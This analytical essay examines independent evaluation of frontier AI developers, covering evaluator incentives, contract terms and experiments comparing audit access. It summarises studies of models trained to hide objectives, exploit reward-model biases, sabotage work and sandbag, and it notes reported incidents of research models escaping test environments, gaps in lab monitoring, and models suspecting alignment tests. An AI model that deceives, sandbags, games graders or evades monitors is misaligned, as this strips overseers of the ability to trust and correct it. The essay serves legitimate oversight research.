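Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators. It is very hard to tell whether a team investigated a company well if it reports only a general judgement. When teams have to explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can recognise the competent ones, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one. Publication also brings in scientists who don't stand to profit from faster progress. Cotra accepts that capacity and trade secrets limit how much can be published. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

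*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which the Washington think tank Brookings published the day before Cotra's essay, discusses how to make the results of the promised access useful. The distinction in its title matters because a company can give evaluators badges, laptops and internal tools, and the public may still learn very little.

### When it pays to stay silent

A simple model shows which findings dependence is most likely to suppress. Suppose an evaluator has found a fault and is deciding whether to publish it. Let V be the value of publishing, A the value of keeping access, and p the chance that publishing this fault will cost the evaluator that access. Publishing is worth it if

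V > p × A

Even an evaluator who cares only about public safety would lose something if the developer shut them out, because they would miss the faults in next year's models.

Suppose that a correct criticism is worth 100 units if the fault is grave and 4 if it is minor. A well-proved criticism has a 90% chance of being right, and a debatable one has a 30% chance. V is the criticism's worth if correct multiplied by its chance of being right. Suppose also that p, the risk of losing access after publishing, is 30% for a grave criticism and 5% for a minor one, however good the proof is. The evaluator stays silent if access is worth more than V divided by p. All the numbers are illustrative.

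| Criticism | Value of publishing (V) | Chance of losing access (p) | Evaluator stays silent if access is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and debatable | 1.2 | 5% | 24 |
| Minor and well proved | 3.6 | 5% | 72 |
| Grave and debatable | 30 | 30% | 100 |
| Grave and well proved | 90 | 30% | 300 |

If access is worth nothing, the evaluator publishes all four criticisms. If it is worth 50, the evaluator withholds the minor and debatable one. At 150, the evaluator publishes only the serious and well-proved one. Deeper access is usually worth more to evaluators, so the access that helps them find faults also gives them more reason to withhold some.

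This order depends on the table's assumption that a grave fault is 25 times as important as a minor one but only six times as likely to get the evaluator expelled. That seems realistic, because a company that expelled an evaluator just after a proven and serious finding would attract attention, whereas it could quietly decline to renew a contract after a series of small annoyances. If companies punished grave findings much more heavily, the evaluator would withhold some of those early too. But even if expulsion were certain, the evaluator would publish the grave and well-proved criticism until access was worth 90, by which point it would already have dropped both minor ones.

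Real evaluators don't do this arithmetic, but they might ask for another round of checks on a debatable claim, soften it until it no longer reads as criticism, or drop it because the report is long and the point seems small. Each decision looks like ordinary editorial caution, but together they can matter a lot. In this model, thirty well-proved minor faults add up to 108, more than the one grave finding that survives.

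The loss of debatable claims is the more serious problem. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, much of the evidence about losing control of AI is both grave and debatable, so evaluators may leave it out once access becomes valuable enough to them.

The model also implies that a harsh report is weak evidence of independence, since even a dependent evaluator would publish the worst and best-proved findings. A harsh but uncertain finding is stronger evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so METR was evidently willing to publish at least one such criticism.

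### How far reputation and other evaluators help

One reply is that an evaluator depends on its reputation. METR is funded by donations, calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority, and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove. If it cleared a model that then caused a disaster, it would become much less useful to donors and companies. Raji and colleagues cite some support for this from other fields. One study found that auditors publicly recognized for accuracy produced more accurate audits than others did, particularly when they had conflicts of interest.

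But staying silent about a fault damages an evaluator's reputation only if someone finds out. Suppose that reputation is worth 200 in the model's units. If silence about a grave, well-proved fault has a 40% chance of being discovered, reputation adds 80 to the value of publishing, and the access needed to keep the evaluator silent rises in value from 300 to about 570. If silence about a minor, debatable fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, reputation adds only 0.2, and the threshold rises from 24 to 28. Reputation therefore mostly protects the findings that were already least likely to be suppressed. It works better when evaluators publish their evidence, because others can then notice what the conclusions left out.

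Access granted by the developer can also compromise findings gradually. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, also had a reputation to lose. Enron paid it for both auditing and consulting, and Raji and colleagues report that its fear of losing a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. The comparison is imperfect because METR takes no cash from the companies it assesses, but METR also has a relationship it would rather not lose.

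The other reply is that several evaluators can check one another. Anthropic says it is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. If three evaluators each had an independent 50% chance of reporting the same fault, at least one would report it about 88% of the time. Omitting the fault would also be riskier for each evaluator, since another might publish it.

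This works only if the evaluators examine the same things and don't all have the same reason to stay silent. If one group tests for biological risks while another reads the logs of internal agents, neither can correct the other. If one company chose all three evaluators and can dismiss any of them, the same fear could silence them all. A company with several evaluators can also replace a difficult one more easily, which raises p. Raji and colleagues note that where auditing lacks common standards, companies can shop around for the auditor they prefer.

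Comparison is also difficult when the decisive facts are secret. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified these incidents.

Evaluators are more useful as checks on one another when some of them have little to lose. Shlegeris says that Redwood mostly doesn't face the problem critics describe, because losing its official relationships with developers would disappoint it but not threaten its existence. In the model, such a group has a low A and can risk publishing minor and debatable criticisms. It can also risk publishing a finding that another evaluator withheld, if it can get the evidence without the company's help.

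## The case that good terms can join deep access to independence

Many people who run or design outside evaluations accept that a dependent evaluator may go easy on a company, but still want deep access. They blame the dependence on particular terms, such as a company veto over the report, which they think a better contract can remove. Some add that no single evaluator has to combine deep access with independence. A team inside the company can read its logs while researchers with ordinary accounts test the product and publish whatever they find.

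### What a fair contract would contain

Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter calls on every frontier company to embed evaluators and give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Under the proposed conditions, no frontier company would own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or offer any reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator would keep full editorial control and disclose its methods, its access and the terms it accepted. Some signatories run organisations that could get this work, so they have an interest in the outcome.

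The letter lets companies redact reports through a time-limited process, so they can't hold up publication indefinitely. They may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is a broad category, and Anthropic could probably have used it to justify most of what it cut from METR's assessment in November.

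The signatories also want each company to embed several organisations, and want those organisations to explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. They say evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. In the earlier model of when evaluators stay silent, such protections lower p, the chance that an evaluator will lose access if it publishes. If p for a grave but debatable finding fell from 30% to 5%, access would have to be worth 600 units, up from 100, for the evaluator to stay silent.

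Charnock and colleagues suggest contract terms for combining deep access with independence. Before work starts, the company and the evaluator would agree which systems, documents and staff the evaluator can use and how it can ask for more. This would make it harder for the company to restrict access after an awkward discovery. Evaluators would disclose their ties, rotate between reviews, and wait for a period before taking a job at a developer they had assessed or at one of its competitors. The drawback of rotation is that each new team has to learn the company's systems. If there are too few people to rotate, colleagues who work outside the company could review the findings instead.

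The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the standard calls for open-ended queries at a minimum and ideally access to the model's internals. They say it also calls for enough computing power and time, and control over scope, methods and how results are presented. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could fix most of these gaps, and the waiting period that Charnock and colleagues propose would cover some of them.

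### Matching the conclusion to the access

An evaluator with a good contract can still claim more than its evidence supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to classify how much confidence an audit's result deserves. These are separate from the access levels described earlier, AL1 to AL3, which classify what a company hands over.

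At AAL-1, which matched the best practice of early 2026, auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they need more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and cover risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

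Access would grow with the level of assurance and the scope of the audit. It could include model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. An auditor who can account for the computing power has some chance of noticing a training run that the company did not disclose. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

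Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators take on a narrower task and try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this to the AI monitors that watch a company's internal agents. It lists six claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent running a rogue deployment, and that the monitors are trusted. The last claim needs checking because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

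The wording of a claim affects what an evaluator looks for. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack because of a gap in its monitoring that its overall monitoring figure did not show. An evaluator testing the claim that monitors cover *every* internal deployment would have had a reason to look for such a gap.

A company could try to escape this kind of test by making few or vague claims. Apollo addresses this by specifying what a developer must be able to claim, as it did with its four claims about scheming. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors judge the company against outside standards and choose their own measures. Both approaches improve on checking whatever the company chose to promise, but neither guarantees that evaluators will find a problem nobody thought to write a claim about. That is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be free to pursue unexpected findings.

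OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports and to show that the result is valid. It gives two examples that support giving evaluators access to more than a model's final answers. In one, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

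In the other example, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

### Why developers want limits

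The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three uses for outside assessors. They can check a developer's own tests, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise and labour that it lacks. Developers bring in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths they expect to be most informative.

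The report gives practical reasons for this caution. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, and may require techniques or infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and safely, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. For models far below a dangerous capability threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check of the company's work may be enough. This is reasonable if the company has measured the distance correctly, but that measurement usually comes from the company's own tests. A company that underestimates its model's capabilities could also underestimate how much outside testing the model needs.

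OpenAI shares reasoning traces with evaluators who need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or evaluation awareness, and METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5. It also asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This gives the company some influence over method, but for a good reason, since a model with poor tools can look less capable than it is. Evaluators can still add their own setups.

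In September 2026, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because there is no hole to close and the delay mainly helps the company prepare its response.

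Charnock and colleagues also take the secrecy problem seriously, since people working on site will come across secrets by accident. They suggest restricting what evaluators can take away more than what they can see. Evaluators could work on company laptops that log their activity, without taking copies out of the building. In exchange, the company could give them access to more of its systems. But a company with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could weaken the evaluation.

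### Payment, redactions and refused access

| Proposal | Evaluator's task | Access | Protection of independence | Limits the company can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Assess systems, incidents and company practices | Same as senior staff doing comparable work | No ownership by developers, no reward tied to findings | Redactions on listed grounds, through a time-limited process |
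| Brundage and colleagues | Verify company claims and check practices against standards | Grows with the level of assurance | Financial disclosure, standard terms, cooling-off periods | Public may get a summary or redacted report |
| Apollo Research | Verify or falsify safety claims | At least what the company's own evaluations relied on | No pay tied to the outcome, recusal for financial interests | Company must justify a refusal |
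| Charnock and colleagues | Examine monitoring, agent permissions and alignment | Same as staff doing similar work, and more on request | Rotation, cooling-off periods, disclosure of ties | Narrow redactions, specific reasons for refusals |
| Frontier Model Forum | Check, challenge or supplement internal tests | Depth the developer considers useful | Assessors can choose their own methods when testing robustness | Intellectual property and security |
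| OpenAI | Test a stated claim and show the result is valid | Reasoning traces where needed | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Confidentiality, and time to fix findings |

The proposals differ on how evaluators should be paid. The Evaluator Forum's letter allows a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Apollo Research works this way and asks its clients for fair market pay, while METR refuses cash from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues expect both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, but urge the field to find alternatives to payment by the audited company. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favorable report, but the hope of being hired again can have much the same effect.

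Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues accept a summarised or redacted public version, provided the board and executives, and sometimes regulators, get the full report. Giving the board the full report helps if it doesn't already know about the problem and is willing to act on it, but does less for outside researchers who want to dispute the evaluator's reading of the evidence. Even a narrow right to redact requires someone to decide which passages it covers. OpenAI's November protocols include a process for disputes, which could cover disagreements over those decisions.

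The proposals also imply different answers on whether an evaluator should mark a company down for refusing access. If developers decide what depth is useful, as in the Forum's report, a refusal needn't count against them. A company that withholds evidence can't earn the higher assurance levels, even if nobody accuses it of hiding anything. Apollo's parity rule goes further by requiring the company to justify the refusal.

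A refusal is some evidence of a problem, but how much depends on how often companies with nothing to hide also refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company in ten has a serious fault in its monitoring. Companies with the fault refuse to share their logs 60% of the time, and the others refuse 30% of the time, for ordinary reasons of secrecy. A refusal then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 18%. If companies had to give specific reasons, and this cut refusals by the sound companies to 10% while the others refused as before, the chance would rise to 40%. This is a reason to lower confidence in a company after it refuses, without treating the refusal as proof of guilt, and to require companies to explain their refusals.

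### Terms a company can take back

Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting evaluators voluntarily. But Altman had promised employee-level access in September, and the November announcement cited the company's commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning his promise. Mowshowitz reads this as an apparent retreat and hopes to be wrong. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise.

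A company can honor its contract with an evaluator and still decline to renew it. Better drafting of AEF-1 can't fix this because, as Bak-Coleman argues, the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing the current evaluation. Protection against retaliation during a contract is still worth having, and longer contracts would come up for renewal less often.

Disclosure makes it easier to see when a company retreats from good terms. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo can report if its access turns out to be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation for auditors and a nonprofit body to oversee them, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. The body could revoke the accreditation of lenient auditors, but a company could still turn away strict ones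 unless the law required it to admit them.

### Who is able to evaluate

All these proposals need evaluators with scarce skills. Charnock and colleagues think banning everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. The same shortage weakens the plan for several evaluators to check one another. If every company draws on the same few organisations, each company's decisions about access affect a large share of the field.

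Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes to study who gets to evaluate AI models. They distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the models, computing power, data and funding it needs. In a 2025 test of AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili. The lead institute ran those tasks, according to the published reports, and the scoring used its tools.

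Among the African projects, teams that controlled only the design of the tests never had more than partial independence. The two that reached high independence controlled both the design and the running of the tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Like Kenya, Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the three joint tests, so national wealth is not the only factor, though the records can't show whether either country chose to leave that work to others.

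Hardware was not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study of fetal ultrasound software led from Barcelona. The study needed only a single consumer-grade graphics processor, but the African sites lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the evaluation themselves. A speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group with high independence, used only about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. Independent work on some questions is therefore cheap, but none of the African benchmarking projects documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of closed ones.

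Standards can make the shortage worse if only well-equipped organisations can meet them. Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 was drafted mostly by organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. Lowering the requirements would admit weaker work, so Adan and colleagues mainly want to change who gets the resources. They call for multi-year access and for joint tests in which each participant runs models directly and leads part of the work.

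This matters for technical reasons as well as for fairness. In the 2025 test of agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and the Kenyan researchers who could have spotted errors in Kiswahili did not control the scoring tools.

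## How much a view inside the model improves an audit

The case for deep access rests on the claim that some faults don't show up in a model's answers. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested how much this matters by planting a fault in a model, or picking a property they could measure exactly, and comparing auditors who had different access. Auditors with more access often did better, but how much better depended heavily on what they were looking for. Some of the most useful access did not involve the model's internals.

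### Trading access against queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the auditor's access, number of queries, and computing power together. If more queries can make up for missing access, a company's refusal to open its model harms the audit less.

The auditor in the experiments is a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer one audit question. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the model's raw score or log-probabilities. Higher levels add activations from the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. Computing power here means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

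Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination of the three resources, 64 times each with different random seeds. They drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line joins deep access with few queries to shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade depth of access for number of queries. If adding a resource never moves the auditor to a better line, that resource is not worth pressing for. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results don't show the best an auditor could do.

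The team's simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A lending model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a gap of 0.15. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Deeper access cut the estimate's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

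A gap in approval rates between groups is a difference in the model's outputs, so looking inside the model is a poor substitute for querying it more. If both rates are near one half, an auditor who simply compares them has a standard error of about 0.5 after two queries per group and about 0.1 after 50.

The results for manipulation detection were very different. Here a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. For example, the auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject, and the developer sends back the model's approval of a similar applicant. The probe has to distinguish honest responses from substituted ones.

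Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a "yes" could belong to either applicant. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the applicant that later layers discard. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

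In the experiment, the developer swapped the input but passed on the activations that the swapped input actually produced. In practice, an auditor who receives activations through the company's own software has to trust that nobody altered those too. As Goyal and colleagues point out, faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer, but it is weaker protection than running the model oneself.

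### The exchange rate for detecting lies

The third task used four real open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

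| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For an auditor with 100 transcripts and no view of the activations, collecting 30 times as many transcripts raises the score from about 0.73 to 0.90. Access to one hidden layer, with no new transcripts, raises it to 0.92. The gains are nearly equal, but with a closed model the auditor can get only the extra transcripts without the company's consent.

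The auditor who has both does much better. At 0.90, the detector ranks the honest reply as more suspicious than the lie in about 10 out of 100 pairs. At 0.98, it does so in about 2. On average, queries could therefore replace most of the benefit of access, but not all of it. Each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less, so a company that gave access to a single layer would have provided most of the benefit.

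These averages hide large differences between models. With the reply text alone, the score ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access brought both to about 0.99. Mistral's model was also the only one where deeper layers kept helping and where more transcripts could fully make up for missing layers. A regulator who bases an access requirement on tests of one model could easily set the wrong requirement for another.

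More seriously, the detectors learned to recognise a particular kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them on lies that the models told for other reasons, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model switched to a different answer under similar pressure, AUROC for two of the models was 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

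More training data and deeper access sometimes made this worse. On average, probes with hidden layers scored 0.015 to 0.028 lower on new lies when they were trained on more transcripts. On the switched answers, probes given only log-probabilities did better than probes given activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the richer data let the probe learn the signs of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies unprompted. An auditor looking for spontaneous lies in a new model has no labelled examples of them to train on, so the 0.67 is a better guide than the 0.98 to how well a probe would work.

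A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. About 98% of its flags would be wrong.

The experiments are simple simulations of audits. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks take only five numbers as input. The largest probe has 200,000 parameters, and the lie-detection probes have at most 30,000. None of the probes adapts its questions to earlier answers, as a human auditor would. The deepest access tested is to activations, so the results don't cover fine-tuning, training data or company records. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. Their evidence supports that advice better than it supports any particular estimate of how much one of these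 can substitute for another.

### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that could show how access changes which hunches human auditors form and follow, which a probe can't show. Its researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that these graders might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47. It exploited the other five as well without being trained to, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the grader, even where users would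 be worse off. The researchers also trained it to keep this aim secret.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which had only API access, failed despite extensive efforts.

According to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Both quickly found features related to grader bias. The other successful team couldn't use these tools, but it had the training data and could sample from the model without the usual restrictions. Its members wrote the opening words of the model's reply as if the model were making private notes, and the continuation revealed the objective.

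That last route required no access to the activations, only the ability to exchange text with the model and write part of its turn. After the game, the researchers found another such method. When they had the model write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the secret, because its training to keep the secret applied mainly to its role as the assistant.

The game provides some evidence for white-box access and is often cited for it, but the winning teams received weights and training data together, so the result can't show which mattered more. With only one team in the API group, differences in skill or luck could also explain part of the outcome. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the biases outright. If a model picked up a bad goal by accident, its training data might contain nothing so explicit.

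Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, dealt with the small sample by having AI agents replay the game many times. A single agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar one.

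### Bigger contests between auditing tools

A test with one planted objective is weak evidence about others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model with 13 sets of tools and could submit ten guesses.

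| Investigator's tools | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that sets up many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

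The three best tools all worked through text. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than chat, largely because the investigator rarely used them or used them badly. Most of the gain came from trying many varied prompts.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most effectively not to confess. Pushing a model towards honesty was particularly harmful, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them.

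Sometimes a view inside the model did help the investigator. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, after features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools that used a helper model.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret fact while denying that they knew it. When an AI auditor questioned the models directly, the best text-based methods uncovered the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds. White-box methods also helped on those two, but less, and almost nothing worked on the third.

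The auditors who did best had more control over the model than many ordinary customers get, so these results don't show that testing through public products works best. Cywiński and colleagues, like Charnock and colleagues, define black-box access broadly. Their definition includes continuing a half-written user message, which they call non-standard for an API. A company could offer this control through a research API without sharing the model's weights or bringing evaluators on site, so evaluators would keep much more of their independence than they do when they work at the company.

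The investigator's limits also affect the ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, often got useful evidence from a tool but failed to form the right hypothesis. A stronger investigator might make better use of activations, but it might also need them less.

Models that don't hide their faults are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor who read transcripts from an automated testing agent correctly classified all five within two hours.

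The agent alone picked out only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but in the overall report it lost these findings among about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A skilled person's attention was decisive here, but that person was an Anthropic researcher who does this job in the company's real audits, so an outsider might not do as well.

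### Activations when nobody planted the fault

All these contests used faults that researchers had planted, which may favour white-box tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that arises by itself. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, and when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

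The team collected thousands of such cases and asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It saw either the transcript alone or the transcript with access to one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight attempt to optimise how the predictor used the tools.

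Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Narrow training on a planted fault leaves a concept in the activations that doesn't fit the context, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. When Gemma misreads code because of a parameter name, the activations reflect both the name and the mistake, and neither is out of place. The auditor needs to know that the name caused the mistake, but descriptions from one of the tools stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

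That tool was the natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It describes activations in words, much as the verbaliser in Anthropic's evaluation-awareness study did. Anthropic considers such tools well suited to auditing because they can "surface things the model knows but doesn't say" (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

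An auditor still has to know whether the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this. When a monitoring model had to choose between an activation's own description and descriptions of other activations, it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one to four false claims in it, the model chose the true description only 56% to 64% of the time. A description can therefore be specific to an activation and still mislead an auditor about an important detail.

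White-box access may still be useful despite these results. Karvonen and colleagues could only use questions that editing the prompt would settle, which anyone with an API account can do. Auditors most need activations when editing the prompt can't settle the question, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so in its output, that it was being tested. The study also excluded tools that alter activations, which Anthropic used to answer that question about Mythos Preview. But the study does undermine the assumption that a tool that succeeds in auditing games will also explain a real model's behaviour.

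### Fine-tuning, raw reasoning and the company's own materials

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when an evaluator suspects a model of underperforming on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A team of auditors received five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests.

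| Auditors' access | Underperforming models caught | Harmless models wrongly accused | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompting and activation probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct verdicts on average. Activation probes gave the auditors some good evidence from inside the models and would have led to somewhat better verdicts in the first round, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. With fine-tuning, they caught the underperforming model they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but they also withdrew their one correct accusation. They had run out of time to fine-tune that model on the test where it was holding back.

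Fine-tuning was much better at recovering a model's full performance than at proving that the model had been holding back. The researchers confirmed after the game that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test had fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. This training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack may not need that proof. They need to know how capable the model is, and fine-tuning brings them closer to the answer whatever caused the low score. The experiment involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide reliable rates. Underperformance that arises on its own may also be harder to undo.

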